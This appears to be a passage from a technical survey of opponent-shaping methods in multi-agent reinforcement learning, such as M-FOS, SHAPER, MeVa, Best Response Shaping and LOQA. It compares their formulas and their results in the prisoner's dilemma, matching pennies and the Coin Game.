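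The result against LOLA is less secure. Lu and colleagues describe M-FOS as the first algorithm to exploit LOLA, but only the version trained with the genetic algorithm did so. The PPO version cooperated with LOLA. The 30 models of Cooijmans and colleagues also cooperated with it, and both players earned −1.02. So a strategy that exploits LOLA exists, but training does not reliably find it.

Cooijmans and colleagues also object that M-FOS can change its policy arbitrarily fast, and that it does so to derail naive and LOLA learners. A LOLA player can only take a gradient step from its current policy, so M-FOS's higher returns reflect both its longer planning horizon and its freedom to jump between policies.

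### Matching pennies and Chicken

In matching pennies, M-FOS won 0.20 per round from the naive learner and 0.19 from LOLA. A player who sticks to 50/50 cannot lose on average, so these gains come entirely from exploiting how the opponent learns. M-FOS repeatedly pushes the naive learner's policy away from 50/50, in a cycle, and plays the side that beats it. Against the same naive learner, LOLA moves towards 50/50 itself, where it cannot win on average. Lee and colleagues reproduced the 0.20 almost exactly, but only with the learning rate in the authors' code, which is ten times the published rate. With the published rate, M-FOS won 0.13.

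Lu and colleagues also report a win of 0.22 over M-MAML, but Cooijmans and colleagues show that this result is invalid because M-MAML was trained for one role and tested in the other. The two players have opposite aims, so a strategy that is good for one is bad for the other.

M-FOS lost to LOLA in Chicken, a game where the player that commits first has the advantage and each player loses 100 in a crash. LOLA players drove straight with high probability after a single update, so M-FOS had little choice but to swerve, and it earned −0.94 to LOLA's 0.87. When Lu and colleagues also let M-FOS choose its first policy, instead of starting with a random one, M-FOS earned 0.5 and LOLA earned −1.5.

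### Training two M-FOS players together

Two LOLA players each wrongly assume that the other isn't trying to shape them, and each attempt to correct this adds another layer of derivatives. M-FOS avoids the problem because it doesn't model the other player's update. If both players use M-FOS, each learns by trial and error in a meta-game that includes the other.

This brings back the original problem that two independent learners in a general-sum game can end up in a bad equilibrium. Lu and colleagues therefore start by training every M-FOS player against naive learners, then slowly lower the probability of meeting one from 1 to 0, until M-FOS players meet only each other. By the time two M-FOS players meet, both have already learned to reward and punish a learner. The idea comes from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's "tracing procedure", in which players start from a shared expectation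 about how others will behave and then adjust to each other.

With this schedule, which Lu and colleagues call meta-self-play, both players earned −1.01 per round in the prisoner's dilemma, and most of their final policies were close to tit-for-tat. In Lee and colleagues' tests, M-FOS players trained only against naive learners scored slightly worse with copies of themselves than naive learners did, while those trained with the schedule came within 1% of the payoff for full cooperation. M-FOS can therefore learn either to exploit or to cooperate, depending on which players it trains against.

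### When the policies are neural networks

A meta-policy can read and write whole policies when each consists of five probabilities. With networks of 100,000 parameters, it would have to take in 200,000 numbers and output 100,000. Even with a single hidden layer of 256 units, the size used in the matrix games, it would need about 77 million weights. Trial and error would also have to search a 100,000-dimensional space, most of which contains no sensible policy. And since many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour, the meta-policy would have to learn that very different inputs can represent the same behaviour.

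For the Coin Game, Lu and colleagues gave player 1 records of play as input instead of policies, so it no longer has access to player 2's weights. A recurrent network reads the batch of games from the last episode and outputs a short list of numbers. A second recurrent network, whose memory resets after every episode, plays the game and takes these numbers as an extra input that changes its behaviour. Player 1 trains both networks together with PPO. It chooses among the behaviours that the second network can produce instead of outputting a new policy each time.

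Each lifetime lasted 16 episodes of 16 moves, against a naive learner that also used PPO. Over a lifetime, M-FOS scored 44.26 and its opponent −24.62, while two naive learners playing each other scored 4.25 each. Two M-FOS players scored 20.56 each after meta-self-play. The naive learner facing M-FOS also picked up a larger share of its own coins as the episodes went on, which is more direct evidence of shaping than the scores.

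Lee and colleagues found M-FOS even stronger than reported, with average scores of 70.89 for M-FOS and −75.00 for the naive learner. In the original experiment the two players' combined score was about +20, so the pair favoured their own colours overall. In the reproduction it was about −4, close to what they would have scored by ignoring colour, so M-FOS's extra points came from its opponent and not from better cooperation. Cooperation between M-FOS players was harder to reproduce. Only one of three runs reached the target, which Lee and colleagues had set at about three quarters of the published score.

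Training for the Coin Game takes about 8 million games with the settings that Lee and colleagues list, while POLA with opponent modelling simulates 2 million games, each longer than these, before each real update of the opponent. Learning from real histories does not necessarily require more play in total, but all of the play has to come from opponents that are actually learning.

### SHAPER

Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, asked which parts of M-FOS are necessary and distinguished two kinds of memory. History is what happened so far in the current episode, which a player needs in order to return cooperation or punish defection. Context is what happened in earlier episodes of the same lifetime, which shows how the opponent is learning. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* describes this distinction as SHAPER's key insight.

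M-FOS uses one network for each kind of memory. SHAPER uses a single recurrent network that keeps its memory from one episode to the next and clears it only at the end of a lifetime. Its weights stay fixed during a lifetime, so it adapts to the opponent only through this memory. In the matrix games, SHAPER has 1,104 parameters and M-FOS has 5,360.

SHAPER trains with evolution strategies, which try many random variations of the network's weights and then move the weights towards the variations that earned more reward. This doesn't require differentiating the game, the policy or the opponent's learning. For the largest games, Khan and colleagues tested 1,000 variations in each of 1,000 generations, with 500 episodes per lifetime. This required at least 500 million episodes and about five days on eight GPUs.

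A naive learner usually updates from a batch of parallel games, but SHAPER's memory in each game records only that game. Khan and colleagues therefore average SHAPER's memories across the batch and mix the result into each one. M-FOS already used a similar step, though its paper did not discuss it. In tests, the averaging helped M-FOS learn faster in the prisoner's dilemma but made no significant difference to SHAPER.

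Khan and colleagues first compared the methods in matrix games of 100 rounds, where the players learn from sampled play instead of the formula. They included the Good Shepherd, a method from 2022 that plays one fixed policy for the whole lifetime and has no memory of its own. All opponents were naive learners, and the first number is the shaper's return per round:

| Method | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies |
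|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | −0.1, −2.8 | 0.9, −0.9 |
| M-FOS | −0.6, −2.3 | 0.8, −0.8 |
| Good Shepherd | −1.0, −1.3 | 0.0, 0.0 |
| Two naive learners | −2.0, −2.0 | 0.0, 0.0 |

The Good Shepherd gains nothing in matching pennies because the opponent eventually learns the best response to any fixed policy. SHAPER can keep changing its behaviour as the opponent learns.

Two further tests separate the effects of each kind of memory. In the first, a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma stopped learning after two episodes. SHAPER switched to exploiting the frozen policy and earned −0.8, while a version without context, whose memory reset after each episode, earned −1.25. In the second, matching pennies with two rounds per episode, SHAPER won 0.5 per round and the version without context won nothing. With 100 rounds per episode, both won 0.5, because a long episode reveals enough about the opponent's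 current policy to exploit it without remembering earlier episodes.

### Larger grid games

The Coin Game is a poor test of this kind of memory. Against a naive learner, the Good Shepherd scored 5.44 per episode and SHAPER scored 4.63, even though the Good Shepherd cannot remember a theft. Khan and colleagues found that the positions on the board often reveal a theft. For example, when both players are on the same square as a coin, they have almost certainly just gone for the same coin, so one of them was taking the other's colour.

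A trained player can also score well by collecting every coin before a beginner reaches it, which leaves the beginner with nothing to learn from. This makes Coin Game results weaker evidence for shaping methods, including M-FOS. Khan and colleagues changed the game so that each player sees the board centred on itself, and then checked that a beginner could learn to collect coins against an experienced opponent.

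They then moved to "IPD in the Matrix", based on a game from the Melting Pot test suite. Two players walk around an eight-by-eight grid, of which each sees only the part near it, and collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins. When one player hits the other with a beam, both receive prisoner's dilemma payoffs according to the mix of coins they hold. A player with one cooperate coin and three defect coins, for example, counts as cooperating with a probability of 25%. The average scores per episode against naive learners were:

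| Method | Shaper | Naive learner |
|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | 22.44 | 21.49 |
| Good Shepherd | 16.16 | 24.35 |
| M-FOS, evolution strategies | 15.49 | 23.88 |
| M-FOS, PPO | 7.42 | 7.28 |
| Two naive learners | 5.56 | 5.56 |

Shaping made both players much better off here, unlike in the matrix games. SHAPER collected most of the coins early in the lifetime, especially the defect coins, so the beginner mainly found cooperate coins. The beginner then earned rewards while holding these coins and learned to keep collecting them. The training method also mattered a lot. In the two M-FOS rows, PPO found little of what evolution strategies found with the same kind of player.

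In a zero-sum version based on matching pennies, SHAPER won 0.14 per episode and M-FOS with evolution strategies won 0.11, a difference well within the spread between runs.

These shapers had all trained only against naive learners. When Khan and colleagues paired them with each other in "IPD in the Matrix", two SHAPER players scored 16.48 each, but SHAPER and M-FOS scored only 7.32 and 5.08 when paired with each other, little better than two naive learners. Skill at shaping naive learners therefore did not reliably carry over to other shapers. Even so, among the four methods that played all five games in Lee and colleagues' 2026 tournaments, SHAPER and M-FOS came second and third overall.

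### How many samples does the meta-game need?

*Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (Fung, Wan and colleagues, 2024) derives a limit on the amount of experience needed by R-FOS, a version of M-FOS that rounds all policies to points on a grid and stores its estimates in a table. R-FOS assigns the highest possible reward to any choice it has rarely tried, so it keeps exploring until it has tried every relevant choice often enough.

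Let S be the number of states in the original game, A the number of actions, n the number of players, and N = S × A the number of entries in one player's policy table. Let g be the spacing of the grid and Γ the discount factor between episodes. If the meta-policy reads whole policies, then with high probability R-FOS comes within ε of the best possible result, apart from a fixed rounding error, in all but about

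$$\frac{\left(\frac{2\sqrt{nN}}{g}+1\right)^{2nN}\left(\frac{2\sqrt{N}}{g}+1\right)^{N}}{\varepsilon^3(1-\Gamma)^6}$$

steps of the meta-game, ignoring logarithmic factors. The first term is the square of the number of possible states of the meta-game, since each state contains n policy tables with N entries each. The second term is the number of policies player 1 can choose from.

The numbers of states, actions and players all appear in the exponents. The memory-one prisoner's dilemma has five states and two actions, so N = 10. With two players and a coarse grid spacing of 0.5, the numerator is about 10⁶². Adding one state raises the first exponent by 8 and the second by 2, and adding a third player raises the first from 40 to 60.

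M-FOS learned this game from about 4 × 10⁸ episodes, so the limit is a poor guide to training time in practice. It applies to a method that treats every grid point separately, whereas a neural network can apply what it learned from one policy to similar ones. Because it is an upper limit, it doesn't prove that shaping requires exponentially many samples.

If the meta-policy takes records of play as input instead, N to the power of 2nh replaces the first term, where h is the length of the record. In single-round matching pennies, N and n are both 2, so each additional step in the record multiplies the limit by 16. Fung and colleagues tested records of two, three and four steps and report growth consistent with this prediction. To make the experiment feasible, they restricted R-FOS to choosing heads or tails instead of whole policies. The version that takes policies as input could not be run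 even in this tiny game because its table did not fit in memory. The analysis covers only naive opponents and leaves meta-self-play to future work.

### Learning the value of a pair of policies

Meta-Value Learning (MeVa), by Cooijmans and colleagues, uses the same meta-game but keeps the gradual steps of ordinary learning. It estimates a meta-value W¹, which is player 1's return now plus its discounted returns after all future updates:

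$$W^1(\theta^1, \theta^2) = V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2) + \Gamma\,W^1(\theta^{1\prime}, \theta^{2\prime}).$$

Here θ¹′ and θ²′ are the policies after both players' next actual updates. Player 1 trains a network to predict W¹ by comparing each prediction with the return it receives plus the prediction for the next pair of policies. It then follows the gradient of W¹ with respect to θ¹, instead of the gradient of V¹ that a naive learner would follow. Player 1 differentiates its own prediction network, but not the opponent's update. Because the network learns from the players' actual updates, MeVa also avoids LOLA's false assumption about its opponent.

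Cooijmans and colleagues first tested MeVa in a game with two stable outcomes, one of which both players prefer. Naive learners reach whichever outcome is closer to their starting point, and LOLA only slightly enlarges the set of starting points that lead to the better one. With Γ above 0.9, MeVa players reached the better outcome from every starting point tested.

In the prisoner's dilemma, MeVa earned −0.55 against a naive learner, which earned −2.00. MeVa did about as well as M-FOS here, despite taking smaller steps. Two MeVa players earned −1.05 each. In matching pennies, MeVa earned 0.24 against the naive learner and 0.30 against LOLA, more than M-FOS did. Training took about five minutes on one GPU. Cooijmans and colleagues did not test MeVa against M-FOS because they saw no fair way to train the two together.

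MeVa depends on several technical choices. For example, when Cooijmans and colleagues trained the network for a single value of Γ instead of a range, MeVa players defected against each other. MeVa also takes both players' parameters as input, so with large policies it would need a network that can process other networks, as would the first version of M-FOS. Cooijmans and colleagues call this MeVa's main weakness, and their experiments use policies with at most five parameters.

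## What changes when the imagined opponent is a best responder?

LOLA and POLA players look only a few learning steps ahead. A real opponent can keep optimising for much longer and may find weaknesses that those few steps did not reveal. In *Best Response Shaping*, Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024) tested POLA for such weaknesses in the Coin Game. They trained six POLA players with Zhao and colleagues' code, froze them, and paired them with a Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations against the frozen player before each move to find the most profitable one. On average, the search earned more by taking some of the POLA players' coins than by always cooperating, and it did not fully cooperate with any of the six.

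Best Response Shaping (BRS) therefore models the opponent as having already finished learning. It trains player 1 against an approximation of the other player's best response, which is the policy that earns that player the most against player 1's current policy.

### The two-level problem

Player 1 chooses a policy, and player 2 answers with its best response:

$$\theta^{2*}(\theta^1) = \arg\max_{\theta^2} V^2(\theta^1, \theta^2), \qquad \max_{\theta^1} V^1\left(\theta^1, \theta^{2*}(\theta^1)\right).$$

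Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, with player 1 as the leader and player 2 as the follower. If the best response changes smoothly with θ¹, the leader's gradient is

$$\nabla_{\theta^1} V^1 - (\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1)^\top \left(\nabla_{\theta^2}\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2\right)^{-1} \nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2.$$

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes LOLA as a one-step truncation of this formula. LOLA's shaping term uses an assumed step size η in place of the formula's negative inverse matrix. In the earlier example with two numbers, ∇₂∇₂V² is −1, so the formula's gradient is 2 − x and player 1 settles at its optimum, x = 2. LOLA reached that point only with η = 1, whereas a player that trains against a best responder doesn't have to guess a step size.

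The follower's best response can also change abruptly when the leader's policy changes slightly. In one of Garrido-Merchán's examples, the leader earns 2 at the ordinary equilibrium, but 3.5 if it commits to playing each of its two actions half the time. At that mixture the follower is indifferent between its two replies. If the leader played its first action slightly more often, the follower would switch and the leader's payoff would drop to about 1.5. The leader's best policy can thus lie at the point where the follower's best response switches.

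### The Good Shepherd

One way to find a best response is to let a learner train until it stops improving. Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) approximated this in *The Good Shepherd* with two nested loops. In the inner loop, a new learner takes 50 gradient steps against a fixed policy. In the outer loop, the shaper adjusts that policy to raise its own return, summed over all 50 steps.

The Good Shepherd solves a slightly different problem from BRS because its sum includes the early steps. In the two-number example, if player 2 starts at y = 0 and takes 50 steps of size 0.1, the sum is highest at x = 1.6. The shaper gives up some of its final return because player 2 takes time to respond. Gerstgrasser and Parkes (2022), in *Oracles & Followers*, show that rewarding the leader during the follower's learning can make the leader prefer a reply that is quick to learn over a more valuable one.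 They consider this aim reasonable when the followers are people who need time to adapt.

Balaguer and colleagues computed the outer update in two ways. The first differentiates through all 50 learning steps, which uses a lot of memory, as any long unrolling does. The second uses evolution strategies, testing 256 altered copies of the policy per update, each against a new learner. Over 10,000 updates, the second method takes 128 million learning steps to train a policy with five parameters.

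The resulting policies matched the best alternative, such as tit-for-tat or always defecting, in 11 of 12 matrix games and beat every alternative in the prisoner's dilemma. Balaguer and colleagues also trained a rule for dividing a shared investment pool among four players and tested it on 236 groups of people. As in simulation, it produced higher total earnings than four standard rules. However, the researchers had to discard 39% of the responses because participants dropped out.

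Aghajohari and colleagues argue that neither version scales, because each new policy requires training a learner from scratch. A network already trained against many policies can respond to a new one immediately.

### Why the leader can miss the value of a threat

A follower that responds immediately creates a new difficulty. Gerstgrasser and Parkes prove that ordinary reinforcement learning can fail against one, using a prisoner's dilemma with altered payoffs for the leader:

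| | Follower cooperates | Follower defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader cooperates** | 0, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Leader defects** | −1, −3 | −3, −2 |

The leader's best policy is tit-for-tat, because the follower then always cooperates and the leader earns 0 per round. But a follower that always cooperates never triggers the punishment for defecting, so the leader gets no evidence that its threat matters. If the leader tries a policy without the threat, the follower always defects. The leader then earns −2 by cooperating and −3 by defecting, so it learns not to punish. Neither tabular Q-learning nor policy gradients can find tit-for-tat in this setting.

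Gerstgrasser and Parkes solve the problem by querying the leader's policy at the start of each episode for its opening move and its replies to cooperation and defection. A follower network, trained beforehand on random leaders, takes these responses as input and plays a best response. The leader's learning algorithm credits each query response with the return from the whole game that follows, so a threat earns credit even if the leader never carries it out. In the matrix games, this took about 50,000 steps of play, while the Good Shepherd with evolution strategies took 1.28 billion to reach similar returns.

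The leader must not be able to tell the questions from real play. When Gerstgrasser and Parkes gave it a signal that separated the two, it learned to answer the questions like a tit-for-tat player and then defect throughout the game.

### The detective

BRS uses a similar follower network, the "detective". Its policy π²(a|s, π¹) depends on player 1's policy as well as the state of the game. Reading 100,000 network weights directly would be impractical, so the detective relies on simulated play. For each action A that it could take, it estimates

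$$\delta_A = \text{expected return of a random player that takes } A \text{ now and then moves at random,}$$

with player 1 following its own policy. In the Coin Game, the estimates come from 16 simulations of the next four moves. If player 1 retaliates quickly after a theft, the estimate for stealing falls. The detective receives these estimates at every time step, along with its usual observations. They depend only on player 1's behaviour, so two networks that always act alike give the same expected values even if their weights differ.

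Each round of training has four steps:

1. The program draws an earlier version of player 1 from a store of 512, adds a little noise to its weights, and trains the detective to maximise its own return against it.
2. It trains the current player 1 against the detective.
3. It trains player 1 against a copy of itself.
4. It adds the new version of player 1 to the store.

In the second step, player 1 follows the gradient

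$$\mathbb{E}\left[R^1 \sum_t \left(\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\pi^1(a^1_t \mid s_t) + \nabla_{\theta^1}\log\pi^2(a^2_t \mid s_t, \pi^1)\right)\right],$$

where R¹ is player 1's return for the game. The first term is the ordinary score-function estimator. The second passes through the detective, and measures how a change in player 1's policy would change the detective's choices. If becoming more retaliatory makes the detective leave player 1's coins alone, this term favours retaliation. The random player often steals in the simulations, so they show how player 1 would react to a theft even when the detective itself never steals.

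Player 1 differentiates through the simulations with DiCE, but it doesn't need to simulate any learning steps. It also doesn't need the real opponent's parameters or learning rule, because the detective takes that opponent's place during training and isn't needed afterward. Player 1 still needs to be able to simulate the game, and it needs player 2's rewards to train the detective. Lee and colleagues therefore count BRS among the methods that need information about the opponent at every update.

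### The six-round prisoner's dilemma

Aghajohari and colleagues first tried the idea in a six-round prisoner's dilemma without discounting, which is short enough for an exhaustive search to replace the detective network. The search tries all 64 sequences of moves against player 1's sampled replies and plays the one that earns the opponent the most. Player 1's gradient includes its replies on every branch, because the replies on rejected branches are why the search rejected those branches.

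Across ten runs, BRS players learned tit-for-tat. Without the self-play step they learned a variant that defects in the first round and copies the opponent from then on, which Aghajohari and colleagues call "cynic-tit-for-tat". The payoffs explain why:

| Player 1's policy | Player 1 against a best responder | Best responder | Each of two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | −8 | −5 | −6 |
| Cynic-tit-for-tat | −7 | −7 | −12 |

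The best responder cooperates with both policies until the last round, when it can defect without punishment. It tolerates the opening defection because it would lose more points by retaliating. Player 1 thus gains 1 point by being cynical, but two cynical players defect on each other for the whole game.

### The Coin Game

In the Coin Game on a three-by-three grid, both player 1 and the detective were recurrent networks. Aghajohari and colleagues trained three BRS players and compared them with the six POLA players, averaging over 32 games of 50 moves for each pairing. The scores are points per time step:

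| Opponent | BRS | POLA | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the shortest path to any coin | −0.11 | −0.03 | −0.31 for a player that always cooperates |
| Itself | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.34 for two players that always cooperate |

The tree search also cooperated with BRS players throughout, and both sides earned close to the full cooperative score. BRS therefore removed the weakness that the search had found in POLA. But the search only approximates a best response, and the experiment used only three training runs. The game is also an easy test of retaliation because, as Khan and colleagues found, the positions on the board often reveal a theft.

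POLA lost less to the program that always defects. This may be because POLA players are generally more ready to defect. In games between the two methods, they opened with cooperation only 56% of the time, compared with almost 100% for BRS players. When a POLA player cooperated and its opponent defected, it cooperated again in 50 of 72 cases, while BRS players did so in only 152 of 950. The POLA figure is hard to interpret because BRS players may have made some of the 72 defections to punish earlier thefts, and forgiving those would be sensible.

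The POLA average also combines results from two kinds of player. Four of the six POLA players cooperated with themselves but lost to the tree search and to other POLA players. The other two exploited cooperative opponents and could not cooperate with themselves. Zhao and colleagues had reported self-play scores close to 1/3 for POLA, so the method was less reliable in this replication.

It is unclear whether BRS needs less compute than POLA. Each BRS run took 48 hours on an A100 GPU, twice as long as Zhao and colleagues reported for a POLA run, though the hardware may have differed. The detective's simulations alone add at least 3,200 moves to every 50-move game.

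### Where does the cooperation come from?

When player 2 is a best responder, player 1 has a reason to retaliate, but also to take more than its share. Suppose player 1 defects in slightly under half the rounds of a long prisoner's dilemma and punishes any defection by player 2 with lasting defection. Player 2 earns just over −2 per round by always cooperating, which still beats mutual defection, while player 1 earns about −0.5. This is extortion, and like the best policy in Garrido-Merchán's example, it leaves the follower almost indifferent between its options.

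BRS players trained without self-play became extortionate in the prisoner's dilemma with exact returns. In the Coin Game, they earned high returns against the tree search, which earned much less than it did against ordinary BRS players. They also exploited unconditional cooperators and failed to cooperate with themselves.

The self-play step prevents this by changing what player 1 maximises. Player 1 follows the gradient of V¹(θ, θ), its return when both players use its policy, and differentiates through both copies. In a symmetric game, swapping the players changes nothing, so the two copies have equal expected returns and V¹ is half their sum. Aghajohari and colleagues use this to prove that

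$$\frac{d}{d\theta} V^1(\theta, \theta) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\left(\nabla_{\theta^1} + \nabla_{\theta^2}\right)\left(V^1 + V^2\right)\right]_{\theta^1 = \theta^2 = \theta}.$$

The self-play step follows the gradient of V¹ + V², as if the two players shared their rewards equally. In a symmetric zero-sum game this sum is always zero, so the step has no effect.

As with any summed reward, the self-play gradient for two random players in the prisoner's dilemma favours cooperation in every state, even after a defection, so self-play alone would at first teach unconditional cooperation. The incentive to retaliate has to come from playing against the detective.

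The self-play step also makes the comparison with POLA uneven, because POLA players maximise only their own returns. The version of BRS without self-play is a closer match to POLA, and it did not cooperate with itself.

Extortion can give way to cooperation even without shared rewards. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained a network against random memory-one policies until it could find a best response during a single game. A second network, trained against a frozen copy of the first, learned to extort it. When two extortionate networks then trained against each other, each maximising only its own return, both became more cooperative. So far, this result comes only from the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

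### Limits of the detective

Aghajohari and colleagues tested BRS only with two players. They suggest treating all the opponents in a larger game as one combined detective, but did not test this. Doing so would assume that the opponents coordinate perfectly, which separate self-interested players may not do.

The detective also has to respond well to new policies, or player 1 may learn to exploit its mistakes instead of preparing for a real best responder. The store of past players and the added noise are meant to give the detective enough variety. In the Coin Game, BRS did nearly as well without either, though its results varied more between runs. Aghajohari and colleagues warn that even the full store may be too uniform for more complex games, since every policy in it comes from player 1's own training.

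Lee and colleagues look for weaknesses more directly by training new opponents to exploit their learned update rule. They add these opponents to the rule's training population and repeat the process six times. In matching pennies, this reduced the rule's measured exploitability from 0.376 to 0.144.

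## Can estimates of the opponent's returns replace imagined updates?

Best Response Shaping trains a separate network to predict how player 2 will respond. LOQA (Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness) replaces this network with the assumption that player 2 favours the actions that earn it the most. Player 1's policy affects what those actions earn, so player 1 can calculate its influence on player 2's choices without imagining any learning steps.

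In the conference talk *Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness*, Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024) gave a reason to abandon imagined steps besides the computation they require. A step has to be large to change player 2's predicted behaviour noticeably, but a large gradient step poorly predicts what a neural network would learn over many small ones.

### Modelling the other player with a softmax

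Let Q²(s, b) be player 2's action value, the return it can expect if it takes action b in state s and both players then follow their current policies. LOQA models player 2's policy as

$$\hat\pi^2(b \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(Q^2(s,b)\right)}{\sum_{b'} \exp\left(Q^2(s,b')\right)}.$$

This formula, called a softmax, gives higher-valued actions higher probabilities but never rules any action out.

Suppose four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma remain, without discounting. Player 1 cooperates whatever happens, and player 2 will cooperate in the last three rounds. If player 2 also cooperates now, it earns −1 four times, so Q(cooperate) = −4. If it defects now, it earns 0 and then −1 three times, so Q(defect) = −3. The modelled player 2 defects with probability

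$$\frac{e^{-3}}{e^{-3} + e^{-4}} \approx 73\%.$$

Now suppose player 1 answers a defection by defecting once in the next round. If player 2 defects, it then earns 0, −3, −1 and −1, so Q(defect) falls to −5 and the probability of defection falls to 27%.

If player 1 retaliated only 10% of the time, defecting would still give the opponent a higher return, so a best responder would still always defect. Player 1 would therefore gain nothing by retaliating slightly more often. The softmax instead lowers the probability of defection from 73% to 69%, which gives player 1 a gradient to follow from the start.

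Aghajohari and colleagues compare the assumption to Soft Actor-Critic, an established algorithm that trains its policy towards a softmax of this kind. In the talk, they present the softmax as approximating player 2's policy after learning, which may differ from its current policy. The modelled player 2 improves its choice in every state at once, but evaluates each choice as if its later play stayed the same. It therefore learns more than LOLA's imagined opponent does in one small step, but less than a full best responder.

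According to Garrido-Merchán, if all players use a softmax with a fixed degree of randomness and they settle, they reach a quantal response equilibrium. This is a Nash equilibrium of a modified game that also rewards players for acting randomly, so even a softmax player with perfectly accurate estimates does not quite maximise the return of the original game.

### The two-term gradient

The probability of a particular game is the product of the probabilities of its starting state, both players' actions and the environment's responses. Player 1's expected return is the sum of its returns from all possible games, weighted by these probabilities. LOQA differentiates this sum using the same rule as the score-function estimator, that the derivative of a probability is the probability times the derivative of its logarithm. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the terms for the starting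 state and the environment's responses drop out of the derivative because they don't depend on θ¹.

Each player's actions contribute one term. With player 1's advantage A¹ in place of its total return, which reduces noise, the gradient is

$$\nabla_{\theta^1} V^1 \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t A^1_t \left(\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\pi^1(a^1_t \mid s_t) + \nabla_{\theta^1}\log\hat\pi^2(a^2_t \mid s_t)\right)\right].$$

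The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. The second is zero for a naive learner. In LOQA, the second term raises the value to player 2 of actions that help player 1 and lowers the value of those that hurt player 1. Best Response Shaping uses a gradient of the same form, with its trained network in place of the softmax.

In the four-round example, player 1 starts by cooperating whatever player 2 does. It could become more likely to defect in the next round after player 2 defects, or after player 2 cooperates. The derivatives of its return are:

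| Player 1 defects more often after player 2 has… | Ordinary term | Shaping term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| defected | +0.73 | +0.79 | +1.52 |
| cooperated | +0.27 | −0.79 | −0.52 |

The ordinary term favours defection in both cases, because defecting always gains player 1 a point in the next round. The shaping term favours defection only as retaliation. Together, the two terms move player 1 towards tit-for-tat.

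The formula is approximate because it assumes that player 2 plays the softmax policy π̂², while the sampled games come from player 2's real policy π². Aghajohari and colleagues do not correct for this difference, so the gradient becomes less accurate the further π² is from π̂².

### Estimating it from ordinary games

To calculate the shaping term, player 1 needs to know how player 2's action values depend on θ¹. It estimates this from the games it has already played. If player 2 took action b at time t, the discounted sum of its rewards from then on is a sample of Q²(s, b). The gradient of this sampled return Q̂² is

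$$\nabla_{\theta^1}\hat Q^2(s_t, b) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k>t}\gamma^{k-t}\, r^2_k \sum_{t<j\le k}\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\pi^1(a^1_j \mid s_j)\right].$$

The inner sum starts after time t because player 1 cannot respond to an action before seeing it. If player 2 tends to lose reward when player 1 retaliates, this gradient shows that more retaliation would lower the value of b.

One game gives a return only for the action that player 2 actually took. For the other actions, LOQA uses a neural network that predicts Q², and treats its predictions as constants. A training iteration has five steps:

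1. The players play a batch of games.
2. Each player's value network learns to predict the reward it has just received plus its own discounted prediction for the next time step.
3. The program uses these networks to calculate the players' advantages.
4. At each time step, it calculates player 2's sampled return in a form that software can differentiate with respect to θ¹, using Loaded DiCE to reduce noise. It puts this return into the softmax, along with the network's predictions for the other actions.
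5. Player 1 follows the two-term gradient. If player 2 also uses LOQA, it does the same with the roles reversed.

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, work out the effect of differentiating only the value of the action taken. The gradient of log π̂² becomes

$$\left(1 - \hat\pi^2(b \mid s)\right)\nabla_{\theta^1}\hat Q^2(s,b).$$

The first factor shrinks the shaping term, especially for actions to which the model assigns a high probability. In the four-round example, if player 2 plays exactly as modelled, the shaping terms shrink from +0.79 to +0.21 and from −0.79 to −0.57. The totals keep their signs, so player 1 still moves towards tit-for-tat, but more slowly.

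This procedure needs about as much computation as REINFORCE. It doesn't simulate extra games, so player 1 doesn't need a model of the environment. Player 1 also doesn't need player 2's policy parameters or learning rule. The gradient contains only player 1's scores, which avoids LOLA's noisy products of both players' scores. However, the return from a single game is noisy, and because the softmax is curved, errors in that return do not average out exactly.

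Player 1 still needs to know player 2's rewards. The published algorithm also gives player 1 access to player 2's actual value network, though Aghajohari and colleagues note that player 1 could train its own estimate instead.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Aghajohari and colleagues first trained memory-one policies in the prisoner's dilemma, using batches of 2,048 games of 50 rounds each. After about 15 minutes on an A100 GPU, the policy was close to tit-for-tat. Lee and colleagues later reproduced this policy in only one of three runs with the published settings, and in none of three runs with the settings in the released code.

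Aghajohari and colleagues give two reasons why the cooperation probabilities did not reach 0 or 1. First, the softmax never assigns a probability of exactly 0 or 1 to player 2's actions, which they believe keeps player 1's policy from becoming fully deterministic. Second, once both players cooperate in nearly every round, the games contain few defections, and further training makes the policy less likely to retaliate. LOQA can therefore lose the threat of retaliation that produced cooperation, and the result depends partly on when training stops.

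### The Coin Game

For the Coin Game on a three-by-three grid, Aghajohari and colleagues used the same type of recurrent network as POLA. They trained ten LOQA players and tested them for 50 games against each other and against other kinds of player. The scores are points per time step:

| Opponent | LOQA | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Itself | 0.3 | 0.35 for two players that always cooperate |
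| A program that always defects | −0.05 | −0.03 for POLA |

LOQA players thus came close to full cooperation with each other and lost little to the defector. In the earlier tests of Best Response Shaping, a player that always cooperated scored −0.31 against a program that always defected, so LOQA players had learned to stop cooperating when the other player did not reciprocate.

All the players in these tests had finished learning. The scores show that LOQA training produces reciprocal policies, but not how a naive learner would change while playing against a LOQA player. The M-FOS experiments measured that kind of influence more directly by letting the opponent learn during the test.

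Aghajohari and colleagues trained LOQA in self-play, with one network playing both sides, and also drew opponents at random from a store of its past versions. The store could hold 10,000 versions and gained one every ten iterations, so a run of 6,000 iterations added only 600 and never filled it. Player 1 therefore practised against opponents from every stage of its training. Garrido-Merchán points out that such a store exposes a player to opponents with different depths of strategic reasoning, in proportions that depend on how the program samples from it.

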